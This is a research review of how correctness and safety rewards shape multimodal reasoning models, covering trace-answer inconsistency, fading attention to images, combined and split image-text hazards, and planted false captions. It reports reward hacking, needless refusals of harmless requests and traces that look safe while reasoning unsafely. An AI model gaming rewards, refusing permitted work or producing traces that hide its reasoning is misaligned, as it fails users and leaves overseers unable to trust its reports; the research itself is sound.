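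A correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, across six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models' reasoning traces looked no different from those written with an image present. The six benchmarks included MMMU-Pro, which Jia and colleagues also used.

The same team fine-tuned a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Rewarding correct answers to questions like these would reinforce learning the question writers' habits, no matter how the model's reasoning trace described the lungs.

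### Other models, other tests

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models on perception, mathematics and puzzles, then had GPT-5 check about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training for disagreement between the reasoning trace and the final answer. Such disagreement persisted throughout training and often increased. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. A model that followed its own reasoning in those cases would have earned less reward, so the reward did not encourage the model to make its answers match its reasoning.

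Cao and colleagues' inconsistency rates aren't comparable with Jia and colleagues' rates. Cao's team counted a trace with no identifiable conclusion as inconsistent, which helps explain why their smallest model had a rate of 100% on one set of puzzles. Adding a reward for consistency cut the inconsistency rate on those puzzles from 16.3% to 3.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but raised it from 10.1% to 15.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model on one mathematics benchmark.

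The rise was steeper in *Faithful GRPO* (2026), which deals with spatial reasoning. Over 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, and inconsistency rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. A version with constraints on the reasoning reached 67.2% accuracy with 1.7% inconsistency. It also scored 86.0% for grounding the sentences of its traces in the image, compared with 72.7% for ordinary GRPO. Grounding and accuracy can evidently improve together, at least on these tasks.

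Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple saw the same general decline when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on counting and spatial questions (*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, 2026). They also warn that results varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than they did with the choice of training data. So small differences between single runs, including some in the table above, deserve caution.

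Zhao and colleagues then tried giving credit only if the answer was correct and the trace agreed with it. This preserved consistency, but the reward worked badly when they also added true and false hints to the training questions to teach the model to check hints against the picture. The model learned to follow the helpful hints, which made full reward easy to get, and didn't learn to tell good hints from bad ones.

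Four closed models the team tested, from OpenAI and Google, were much more consistent than the open ones. Better training may be the reason, but the developers haven't published enough detail to tell. OpenAI releases only a summary of the reasoning trace for at least one of the four, o4-mini, and a summary could omit contradictions.

None of these tests establishes whether a trace reflects how the model produced its answer. Zhao and colleagues say they measured agreement between the trace and the answer, not the internal process. Some evidence on whether traces reflect that process favours reinforcement learning. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models trained with it mentioned misleading cues much more often than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which almost never did. The two groups of models also differed in developer and size, so the training method may not explain the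 whole difference. Even the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text.

### Looking less as the trace grows

A trace can lose its grounding in the image as it gets longer. For each new token, the model's attention weights determine how much it uses each earlier token, including the visual ones. Each set of weights adds up to one, and the number of visual tokens is fixed, so the image's share of attention can shrink as the trace adds more text.

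Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the first stretch of reasoning, then levelled off. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak. For one of the models, Vision-R1, 55% of errors were in perception and 33% in logic. The model could have avoided about a third of the perception errors by stopping earlier.

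That last figure is probably too high, because Tian and colleagues counted an error as avoidable if any of several early stops gave the right answer, and a lucky guess would qualify. Their intervention is better evidence. They showed the model the image again at four points in the trace, which restored its attention to the picture and improved accuracy by around 1.5%. This suggests that lack of attention was causing some wrong answers, but not many.

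They also trained a model with an added reward for correctly judging statements about the image at 20 points along its reasoning trace. The model averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for Vision-R1. Early in training, its perception score dropped sharply while it was learning to get answers and formatting right. The researchers suggest that the model temporarily paid less attention to the image because it was learning those two things.

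Ignoring the image partway through reasoning can be harmless if the model has already written down what it needs. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an earlier test in which removing the image halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy on hard mathematics questions only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The model may have been neglecting the image, or it may have already copied the relevant lengths and angles into its trace and no longer needed the image.

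*Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) found that whether low attention to the image predicts a wrong answer depends on the task. Raghu and Pandev drew boxes around the necessary evidence in 900 images and tracked three models' attention to it. Attention to the evidence fell by more than half between the start of the reasoning trace and the end of the answer, for every model on every benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, two of the models were especially likely to be wrong when they answered confidently with little attention to the image. The paper found no such pattern on MathVista, where a model can often turn a diagram into symbols and continue from there.

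One reported failure involves an altered map. The model looked at the map early in its reasoning trace but relied midway through on what it knew about the usual version, and it gave a wrong answer with 87% confidence. On the unaltered map it answered correctly with 90% confidence, so confidence alone would hardly have distinguished the wrong answer from the right one.

Raghu and Pandev caution that they measured attention, not its causal effect, and that their models had at most about 8 billion parameters. Neither paper shows that correctness rewards cause the decline, because both track attention within a response rather than comparing it before and after training. However, a correctness reward doesn't penalize the decline when the final answer is right. This would matter most for details that become relevant late in a long trace, such as a warning symbol in the corner of a photo.

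## How misleading or dangerous images lead reasoning astray

A warning symbol in the corner of a photo matters a great deal if the user asks whether to drink what the photo shows, but hardly at all if the question is about geometry. Images can contribute to an unsafe answer in three ways, and a correctness reward affects each differently.

In a combined hazard, text and an image that are harmless separately become dangerous together. A request for tips on lighting a charcoal grill is ordinary, and so is a photo of the inside of a tent. Together they suggest that the user plans to light the grill inside the tent, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

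In a split request, the user asks for something harmful but puts the part that reveals the harm in the image, as a picture of an object or of written words. The typed text looks harmless, so a model that checks only the text has no reason to refuse.

Some images or their captions contain a false statement, such as a wrong label on a container. The statement may mislead the user as badly as it misleads the model.

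The picture often shows whether a statement is true, so questions that contain false statements can have an answer key. Rewarding correct answers could therefore teach a model to check statements against the picture. Combined hazards and split requests are usually open-ended, so training on correct answers tends to leave them out.

### A bottle marked "water"

Take an invented example. A photo shows a plastic bottle with "water" handwritten on a strip of tape. Below the tape is a printed corrosive-hazard symbol, in which liquid eats into a hand and a metal surface. The user asks how much to drink after a run. An unsafe response could go like this:

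1. The handwriting on the bottle reads "water".
2. The bottle therefore contains water.
3. After a moderate run, about half a litre of water is a sensible amount.
4. Final answer: drink about half a litre.

The only bad inference is in step 2. Step 1 reads the tape accurately, step 3 is reasonable advice about water, and the final answer follows from the trace, so a judge model comparing the two would find no inconsistency. This trace omits the symbol. In another, the model might mention it, suppose that somebody had rinsed out an old container, and give the same advice.

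The handwriting and the symbol conflict, which is reason enough for a safe response to tell the user not to drink any of the liquid, even if it doesn't identify what the liquid is.

Training rewards the habit behind step 2 because the values and names printed on charts and diagrams nearly always agree with the answer key. Suppose a model answers half of its attempts at a chart question by copying the number above a bar, and half by checking that number against the bar's height. Copying is right 95% of the time, but checking is right only 85% of the time because the model measures heights imprecisely and sometimes overrules a correct number. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO gives copying an average advantage of +0.17 and checking −0.17.

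Now suppose that some charts carry a misprinted number, and that the answer key uses the value shown by the bar. On those charts copying always fails, while checking still works 85% of the time, so the average advantage becomes −0.86 for copying and +0.86 for checking. With these invented figures, training favours checking overall only if more than about 16% of the charts have misprints. Ordinary collections of charts probably contain far fewer.

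Trusting a label is usually sensible. If 98 of every 100 bottles marked "water" contain water, "water" is the best answer to a quiz question about what a bottle contains. But if the other two contain something corrosive, a 2% chance of swallowing it is far too high. A correctness reward can't capture this difference, because a wrong answer scores zero whether it misreads a chart or leads someone to drink a corrosive liquid. The reward would work as intended if a developer wrote a training question about the bottle with "none" as the right answer, but the developer would have to think of the hazard first.

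### False captions and planted reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when text contradicts a picture, using harmless everyday scenes. For questions about counting and spatial relations, such as how many chairs are in a photo, they chose a wrong option at random and wrote a caption that asserted it. In a second test, they put the false statement at the start of the model's own reasoning trace and let the model continue. They ran both tests on five open models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning.

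Accuracy fell substantially in both tests. It recovered when the researchers added a few words of doubt, such as a note after the caption saying it could be wrong. True captions raised accuracy, and adding doubt lowered it again. The answers evidently depended a good deal on how the text was phrased, even though the picture didn't change.

When the trace began with false text, two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, were confidently wrong. The probability they gave to the right option fell close to zero, while their overall uncertainty changed only moderately. When the researchers added "I'm not sure" to the options, the five models chose it between 0.3% and 10% of the time on average with false captions, and their accuracy fell slightly. In the bottle example, the sentence "the bottle therefore contains water" could have the same effect as the planted text.

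The traces did little to improve accuracy on these questions. When Zhao and colleagues made the models answer after an empty trace, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and rose by more than 5 points in the other two.

The closed models lost less accuracy to false text. They often detected the conflict, but sometimes went with the picture and sometimes with the caption. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket", which made the misleading caption fit. A trace that explains away the symbol on the bottle would contain the same kind of mistake.

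The five open models differ in their data, rewards and training methods, so comparing the finished models can't show whether the reward caused the weakness. The researchers came closer with their own training runs, in which they rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for correct answers, plus a little for format, and tested it at intervals. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* lists a KL coefficient of zero, so no penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Even so, accuracy under both false captions and planted reasoning rose during training. The models still did markedly worse with a false caption than without one, unless their training had included such captions.

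Those captions were among the hints described earlier, which appeared on 40% of the counting and spatial questions. The other hints were openings for the reasoning trace, and half of all the hints were false. Training on these hints with the ordinary correctness reward brought accuracy under false captions close to normal. It helped less against planted reasoning, perhaps because the model had learned to treat a caption as optional context but to continue a trace it had already begun. A correctness reward can therefore teach a model to check at least captions against a picture, if enough of the text in training is false.

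The open models that best resisted a planted false start also gave answers that most often disagreed with their traces. Such a model might write that the bottle contains water and then tell the user not to drink it. The user would be safe, but someone checking on the model would learn little from its trace. A model that follows its trace closely is easier to monitor, but a false start is more likely to lead it to a harmful answer.

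### Harmless apart, dangerous together

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a photo of two household products, a bleach disinfectant and a toilet cleaner that contains hydrochloric acid. The user asks for help following bathroom cleaning instructions that call for both. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, yet models frequently calculate the quantities as if the request were routine. The calculation may well be correct, and a reward for correctness trains models to calculate.

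The test set SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Outputs") contains 167 cases from nine domains in which inputs that are safe separately become hazardous together. Yi and colleagues show one in which a user asks for a slogan to promote an extreme eating challenge. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote slogans. The researchers' own model, SaFeR-VLM, pointed out the health risks, declined and suggested safer alternatives. The example is debatable, since eating contests are legal and some people would accept a slogan with a warning.

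MSSBench, which accompanies the paper *Multimodal Situational Safety*, also pairs text and images that look harmless separately. Yi and colleagues tested a range of models on both sets and on others whose harmful content is more explicit. A judge model rated the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately, from −3 to 3. The table gives the share that received a 3, averaged over reasoning and answers.

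| Model | MM-SafetyBench (explicit) | BeaverTails-V (explicit) | SIUO (combined) | MSSBench (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93.5% | 87.5% | 50.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.3% | 63.9% | 51.5% | 37.8% |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 61.1% | 55.6% | 46.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.5% | 38.1% | 34.7% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.8% | 43.6% | 35.6% | 10.5% |

Every model in the table did worse on combined hazards, and GPT-5-mini, the safest on explicit ones, had some of the largest drops. These figures don't measure how often the models gave dangerous answers, because the scale also marks down some safe ones. Under the judge's instructions, only an "ideal refusal" that explains the risks and offers alternatives scores a 3, a curt refusal scores 0, and a plain helpful answer to a harmless request has no obvious place on the scale. All five models date from 2025, and newer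 ones may do better.

Some combined hazards depend on what the user intends. Cai and colleagues change their bathroom request to "follow the instructions on the labels", which doesn't specify whether the user means to use one product or both. If the model assumes both, careful reasoning from that assumption still leads to a dangerous answer. The model would do better to ask, but a correctness reward gives no credit for a clarifying question.

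Cai and colleagues built 3,912 ambiguous requests like this one and trained models to ask before continuing. At each step of the reasoning, their system computes

u = 0.5 × uncertainty + 0.5 × risk

where both quantities run from 0 to 1 and a learned score estimates the risk. The model asks a question if u reaches 0.65. Uncertainty alone would be a poor trigger, since a model can hesitate between two safe phrasings or commit to a dangerous assumption without hesitating at all. But the formula only partly solves this problem. At the maximum risk of 1, a model with no uncertainty scores 0.5 and doesn't ask. If it were sure that the bottle contained water, the system wouldn't interrupt it, however high the risk score.

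Even so, the Qwen2.5-VL version's average safety score across the benchmarks rose to 82.8, from 76.2 with the group's earlier method, which trained only the reasoning steps. Needless refusals on one test of over-caution fell from 38.4% to 19.7%. The model can ask a question when a request is unclear, so it has less reason to refuse.

### Recognizing the danger but not acting on it

A model could miss a hazard created by an image and a request together because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly and still judged the combination safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) distinguishes these causes using pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ only in one word of the request or one small edited region of the image. A separate question tests whether the model can identify the edit.

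In 78 cases, a model judged an unsafe image to be safe. In 61 of them (78%), it still answered the question about the edit correctly, which suggests that better perception would have fixed fewer than a quarter of these errors. However, this inference is incomplete because a direct question tells the model where to look. A model may name the symbol on the bottle when asked about it, yet not use that information when the question is about drinking.

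The study also traced how the verdict forms inside the models. It copied the internal state from the safe version into the run on the unsafe version, one layer at a time, and measured how much the verdict changed. It did this at the edited region, the text after it, and the final token. The verdict formed in three stages, and information passed from one place to the next at nearly the same layer whether the edit was in the image or the text. Strengthening the attention from the text to the most hazard-related parts of the image recovered about half of the missed hazards. Because this result comes from an intervention rather than just a correlation, it is fairly good evidence that the models had the relevant information but used too little of it.

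*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Qwen2-VL, which is not a reasoning model. Danger signals from the image fade as they pass through the network's layers, although its language model has the safety knowledge to respond to them. Adjusting only the riskiest 0.5% to 1% of visual tokens was enough for an effective defence. Adjusting deeper layers made the model worse at understanding images.

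General reminders to be careful may not help much. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) found that models paid little attention to dangerous objects in an image when they processed the user's request. Adding a safety instruction did not increase that attention, but adding a short description of the image did. This suggests that asking a model to describe everything in the image might help more than telling it to be safe, although attention is only an indirect sign of what influences an answer.

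Models can also use longer reasoning to defend a bad judgement instead of correcting it. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from early signs in a video that something risky is about to happen. The researchers compared each model's reasoning with the signs of risk that people had marked. Predictions were generally more accurate when the reasoning mentioned those signs. But in one group of videos where the reasoning was only weakly related to them, accuracy fell to 15.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. In these cases, the models justified wrong answers with irrelevant or misleading details rather than simply leaving out the risk.

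### Requests split between text and image

Requests split between an image and typed text exploit a skill that developers want models to have. For example, a photographed exam question may contain all the essential wording, with only "solve this" typed underneath. The model has to read the picture, combine it with the typed text and carry out the resulting task. Training on correct answers rewards these steps, none of which involves checking whether the task is harmful.

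GPT-5-mini has the table's best result on MM-SafetyBench, 93.5%, which suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent harm from images like these. Preventing harm is harder when the user spreads a request over several pictures, so that its purpose becomes clear only from how the pictures relate. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) introduces a test set of such requests and gives an example comparing models at three levels of general reasoning ability. In it, the middle and strongest models both worked out what the user wanted but failed to recognize that it was harmful. The middle model gave a flawed, incomplete procedure, while the strongest gave a detailed and dangerous one.

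That is only one example, but the mechanism is plausible. Weak reasoning can prevent harm by accident, because a model that can't work out a harmful request can't fulfil it. Training for correctness removes this protection if it improves a model's ability to connect images without also improving its judgement of what a request is for. The same ability makes the model more useful to people with harmless requests, so weakening it to prevent harm would make the model less useful to them.

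Stronger reasoning can also help a model notice a harmful purpose. *Think in Safety* (2025) evaluated 11 multimodal reasoning models and found that long reasoning sometimes improved safety, and that safety declined less on tests of safety awareness than on deliberate attacks.

### Attention drift and unsafe patterns

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Reason Safely*, attribute the lower safety of multimodal reasoning models to two mechanisms. One is visual attention drift, in which a model relies less on the image and so overlooks risks that depend on it. The other is unsafe patterns in the reasoning itself, which may start badly, for example by accepting a harmful task as legitimate, or start with some caution that weakens as it goes on.

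*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* found that prompting models to reason significantly reduced their attention to the parts of an image that mattered for the answer. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* found that models that paid more attention to visual tokens were much better at multimodal reasoning, with a correlation of 0.96. Both findings can hold, because attention can fall while a model writes and still be higher in better models. Together, they suggest that training could reduce models' neglect of the image.

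Zhang and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reason from explicit safety policies. Preference training then favours safe, informative responses over harmful or needlessly cautious ones. The researchers report large reductions in harmful output and competitive performance on general tasks.

More detailed figures are available from papernotes' *Teach to Reason Safely*, a machine-written summary of the paper, so they are best treated as provisional. It lists 476 failures by the reasoning model R1-Onevision on BeaverTails-V, and how many remained after the remedy:

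| Failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed start to the reasoning | 331 | 27 |
| Caution that weakened along the way | 88 | 30 |
| Visual attention drift | 57 | 19 |

If these counts are right, attention drift explained only 12% of the failures. Most of the harm came from how the model began to reason about the request, and redirecting its attention to the picture might not change that. But BeaverTails-V has many explicitly harmful requests, and drift could matter more for combined hazards.

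According to papernotes, harmful responses on SIUO fell from 83.8% to 12.6%, or from 140 of the 167 cases to 21. *MSR-Align* (2025), a simpler method that fine-tunes models on reasoning that cites safety policies, left 14 harmful responses but refused more harmless requests, 86% compared with 69%. The summary puts the untreated model's refusal rate at 79%, which is hard to believe of a model that complied with so many harmful requests, so the measure may be capturing something other than plain refusals.

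According to the same summary, the researchers made their training examples by having GPT-4o describe each image in words and DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning that labelled each judgement as coming from the image or the text. DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, so it was citing visual evidence from pictures it had never processed. If GPT-4o's description left out the symbol on a bottle, DeepSeek-R1 couldn't have detected the danger.

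None of these studies isolates a final-answer reward as the cause. Zhang and colleagues studied finished reasoning models, whose training differed from ordinary models' in several ways at once. One of their two main models, LLaVA-CoT, learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning without any reinforcement learning, so its failures can't be due to such a reward. Qwen2-VL, which isn't a reasoning model, also loses signals of danger. Zhao and colleagues did track a model as it trained on a correctness reward, but they measured mistakes about harmless things such as chairs and cats, and the model's answers became harder to mislead on those.

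## Rewards that check only whether a response looks safe

Developers can include safety in reinforcement learning by rewarding a model for safe responses. The training set can then include open-ended questions about hazards, which a correctness reward can't grade. But the simplest way to grade safety is to look for signs of caution, such as an apology or a refusal, and a model can learn to produce these without using the picture.

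Yao and colleagues tested several rewards of this kind on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. They collected questions about images from existing safety benchmarks. A much larger Qwen model labelled each question benign, ambiguous or risky and wrote a reference response, answering benign questions normally and briefly refusing risky ones. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate responses like these, then trained it with GRPO on 415 benign and 234 risky questions. The main test had 239 benign and 81 risky questions.

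The researchers used versions of Qwen3-VL that answer without a separate reasoning trace. Their results therefore show how a reward changes final responses, but give only indirect evidence about reasoning.

### A reward for refusing

Their first reward, which they label "outcome-only", is the refusal reward described earlier. It doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong answer to a benign question earns the same 1.5 points as a right one.

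The reward also includes a small penalty of 0.01 points per word. Suppose all eight responses to a benign question are answers, four of them 20 words long and four 100 words long. The long answers earn 0.8 points less and the standard deviation is 0.4, so GRPO gives the short answers an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. GRPO would assign the same advantages if the reward measured correctness and four answers were right and four wrong. Once a model reliably answers benign questions and refuses risky ones, this reward mostly trains it to be brief.

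Yao and colleagues blame needless refusals on an imbalance in the rewards. Refusing a risky question earns 6 points more than answering it, while answering a benign question earns only 3 points more than refusing it. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which largely cancels that difference. If half of a group refuses, the half with the higher reward gets an advantage of about +1 and the other half about −1 for both kinds of question. On clearly labelled questions, the bigger problem is probably that the reward doesn't take the content of the response into account.

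### Counting the failures

A separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluated the results. It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response, along with the response under test. Yao and colleagues computed three rates from its judgements, which a test of ten questions can illustrate:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the evaluator classes as hacking, such as needless refusals, stock replies and answers that ignore the picture. If four of the ten fit, the rate is 40%.
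- The newly rewarded failure rate covers only questions on which the training reward scores the new response above the one the model gave before reinforcement learning. If there are five of these, and three of the new responses are hacking, the rate is 60%.
- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the evaluator gives the new response a lower mark out of ten than the old one. If six of the ten marks fall, the rate is 60%.

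With the refusal reward, the hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But 54.9% of the larger model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. A response can get worse without counting as hacking, such as when a detailed answer shrinks to one vague sentence.

The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate, so the responses that gained reward failed more often than the rest. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures instead of just inheriting old ones. The newly rewarded failure rate doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't depend on whether the old response also failed. For example, a needless refusal that became ten words shorter in training would earn more reward and count as newly rewarded, even though the old response was a needless refusal too. The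 rate of worse responses is better evidence because it compares the old and new responses directly. However, it counts any drop, however small, and the evaluator knew which response came from the trained model.

None of the criteria for hacking covers helping with a risky request, so these figures mainly describe responses that are too cautious or too empty. A model could have a low hacking rate and still be dangerous. The worse rate does include dangerous help, but about three quarters of the test questions were benign.

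### Adding a reference answer

The second reward also compares the response with the reference. Apart from the same small adjustments for length and repetition, it is:

0.5 × refusal score + 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

On a benign question, the refusal score is now 1 for an answer and −1.5 for a refusal. An answer that contains 36% of the reference's words gets 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 points. An answer with 4% of them gets 1.1, and a stock refusal with 4% gets −0.15. The refusal reward would have given the two answers the same score, apart from any difference due to length.

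This helped models of every size. The 32-billion-parameter model's hacking rate fell to 11.9%, and the share of its responses that were worse than before reinforcement learning fell to 26.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less convincingly. Its hacking rate fell from 19.1% to 14.5%, but 41.7% of its responses were worse than before, and its average mark rose by just 0.01 out of ten.

Some of the gain may come from style. The same large Qwen model wrote the references for training and for the test, and the evaluator could consult the test references. A model that picked up the references' wording could score better without understanding more. Word overlap is also a crude measure of meaning, since "these cleaners are safe to mix" and "these cleaners are not safe to mix" differ by only one word.

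Yao and colleagues then added ambiguous questions to both the training and test sets. With the refusal reward, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. That reward gives more points for refusing an ambiguous question than for answering it, so some increase was likely. But the version with reference answers slightly favours answering, and its hacking rate also rose, from 25.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model and from 11.9% to 15.8% for the largest. The reference for an ambiguous question was an answer with a brief safety note, which is harder to match than a plain answer or refusal. The extra failures may therefore come from the harder test as well as the training.

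*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained text-only models on harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests, and recommends including the ambiguous ones to reduce refusals while maintaining safety. It used one reward for safety on harmful requests and another for task completion on all others, so refusing an ambiguous request earned little reward.

A further experiment compared training algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward that gave 5 points for one exact sentence of apology, whatever the question. GRPO resisted this shortcut best. A related algorithm, RLOO, was vulnerable to it, while another, DAPO, did much better when training a model with 8 billion parameters than one with 2 billion. This stress test shows how readily an algorithm finds a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how often models find one under rewards that developers would use.

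### Checking for visual evidence

None of these rewards uses the picture. For the third reward, a Qwen model listed the objects, people and actions in each training image, about 19 items on average. The reward gave credit for mentioning listed items and deducted points for words in neither the list nor the reference, to discourage invented details.

Hacking went up at every size:

| Parameters | Refusal reward | With reference answer | With reference answer and image keywords |
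|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

This is probably because a model can name objects without describing the scene correctly. If the list contains "child" and "knife", then "the child is holding the knife" and "the knife is out of the child's reach" get the same credit for evidence, although only one can be true. The penalty lowers the score for an accurate detail that the list omits, but not for a false statement made of listed words. The increases are also small. For the smallest model, 2.2 points is about seven of the 320 test questions, and the result is persuasive mainly because the increase appeared at all four model sizes.

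In another experiment, a judge model looked at the image and decided whether the response's main claims were based on it. This lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps if the check is reliable but otherwise does harm. That is plausible, but the judge was tested on chart questions and the keyword check on safety questions, so the comparison changes both the task and the check. Claims about charts may be easier to verify. The judge was also Qwen3-VL-235B, the same model that evaluated the results, so the trained model may have learned that judge's preferences. A fairer comparison would test both checks on the same safety questions and use a different evaluator.

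The researchers' formula for using the judge on safety questions has a more basic gap, because it gives refusals a neutral grounding score of zero without sending them to the judge. A model could refuse because of something that isn't in the picture and receive no penalty.

### Refusing for the wrong reason

In the earlier example, a user asks for tips on lighting a charcoal grill and sends a photo of the inside of a tent. A model might refuse on the false grounds that the photo shows a weapon. Refusing is safer than giving the tips, so a grader that checks only for a refusal gives full marks, even though the user still hasn't learned about carbon monoxide. Training then reinforces the false statement along with the refusal.

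A model can learn to refuse a question about using a grill in a tent without learning to recognize the hazard. It may then refuse the same question about a grill in a garden, or answer it when the tent looks different. Inventing evidence and refusing needlessly can both be reward hacking, since both can earn reward without the judgement the reward was meant to encourage.

Some models refuse more often merely because an image is present. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky but don't mention an image. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest model in Yao and colleagues' study, refused 40.0% of them without the image and 74.1% with it. Ordinary photographs had a similar effect. The refusal rate of the largest Qwen3-VL model that Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested rose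 only from 40.6% to 42.5%, and some other models refused fewer harmless requests with the white image. For a model like Qwen3-VL-2B, rewarding refusals of risky questions could strengthen a tendency to refuse that has little to do with what the image shows.

The wording of a refusal is also a poor guide to what the model has recognized. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked models 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images, and sorted the refusals by the reason given. InternVL3-2B refused 125 times, citing missing or unsuitable evidence in 77 cases and giving no clear reason in the other 48. Supervised fine-tuning raised its refusal rate from 13.9% to 87.7%, but up to 31% of the fine-tuned model's responses, depending on the prompt, mixed refusal language with an attempted answer. A program that searches for "I cannot"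 would count many of these as refusals.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested whether practice at refusing is enough to make a model decline when an image is blank or wrong. One model trained on examples that included such images, which it had to decline to use. Another received the same amount of data and the same refusal wording, but its examples paired real images with questions that no still image could answer. The second model was less likely to decline blank or wrong images, because it had learned the refusal wording without learning to check for that kind of missing evidence.

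The same weakness appears with harmful requests. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* found that many responses labelled safe were only superficially safe. Only a few strong closed models consistently identified the harmful content and explained the risk. GPT-4o-mini tended to give the same simple refusal to many different requests.

### Scoring the answer more carefully

Training methods other than reinforcement learning can also cause needless refusals. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking on VLGuard, a collection of safety examples, and its refusal rate on harmless questions about images rose from 27.0% to 98.3%. With their own reinforcement learning method, the rate was 24.3%, even though that method also detects refusals by keyword. The difference may arise because a response gets credit for refusing or answering only if the model has also correctly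 stated whether the image and text are safe together. The model states this in its reasoning trace, so the reward depends on more than the outcome.

OpenAI found a way to discourage needless refusals while scoring only the final response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward equal to helpfulness × safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the tent example, instructions for lighting the grill might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A response that explained the danger and suggested cooking outside might score 0.9 and 1, for a reward of 0.9. A reward for refusing would instead rank the bare refusal above this last response.

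OpenAI compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models. The new method's responses were safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe when the request was openly malicious. Its safe responses were also more helpful. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, so we shouldn't assume that every reward that scores final responses has the faults of a keyword search.

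This reward still doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) suspect that giving the whole response one score helps explain why text-only models' reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Their evidence is that several models rarely explored harmful ideas when reasoning about 1,000 harmful requests. But a model may not need to explore much before refusing an openly harmful request, so this behaviour could equally be good judgement.

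In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe reasoning survives when training rewards safe answers. They rewarded a text-only reasoning model with 8 billion parameters for the safety of its final answers, then tested it on 500 harmful requests. Safe answers rose from 79.8% to 98.8%. The share of reasoning traces with a sentence that recognized the harm and acted on it, by refusing or changing course, rose from 56.6% to 71.0%.

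A safety-verdict reward improved the reasoning without scoring it, but 29% of the traces still didn't recognize the harm. Most of these traces weren't harmful themselves. Under a broader test that also accepted traces containing nothing harmful, the trace and the answer disagreed about safety in only 3.7% of responses. Adding a score for the reasoning raised the share of traces that recognized the harm only slightly, to 72.8%, and lowered the share of safe answers to 95.4%.

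These results are much more favourable to outcome rewards than Yao and colleagues', probably because the grader was a trained safety model instead of a list of phrases. The training data may also have taught the model to recognize harm more often than the reward alone would have, because in half of the examples the model had to recover from unsafe reasoning that the researchers had planted.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) compared reasoning traces with final answers in 15 models. In every model, the traces contained more severe safety problems on average than the answers. The gaps were small because most responses had few problems, but some safe-looking answers followed clearly unsafe traces. A grader that reads only the answer would pass these responses. Models that reason about images can also misread the picture, an error that Zhou and colleagues' text-only test couldn't measure.

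## Does this training make models less safe?

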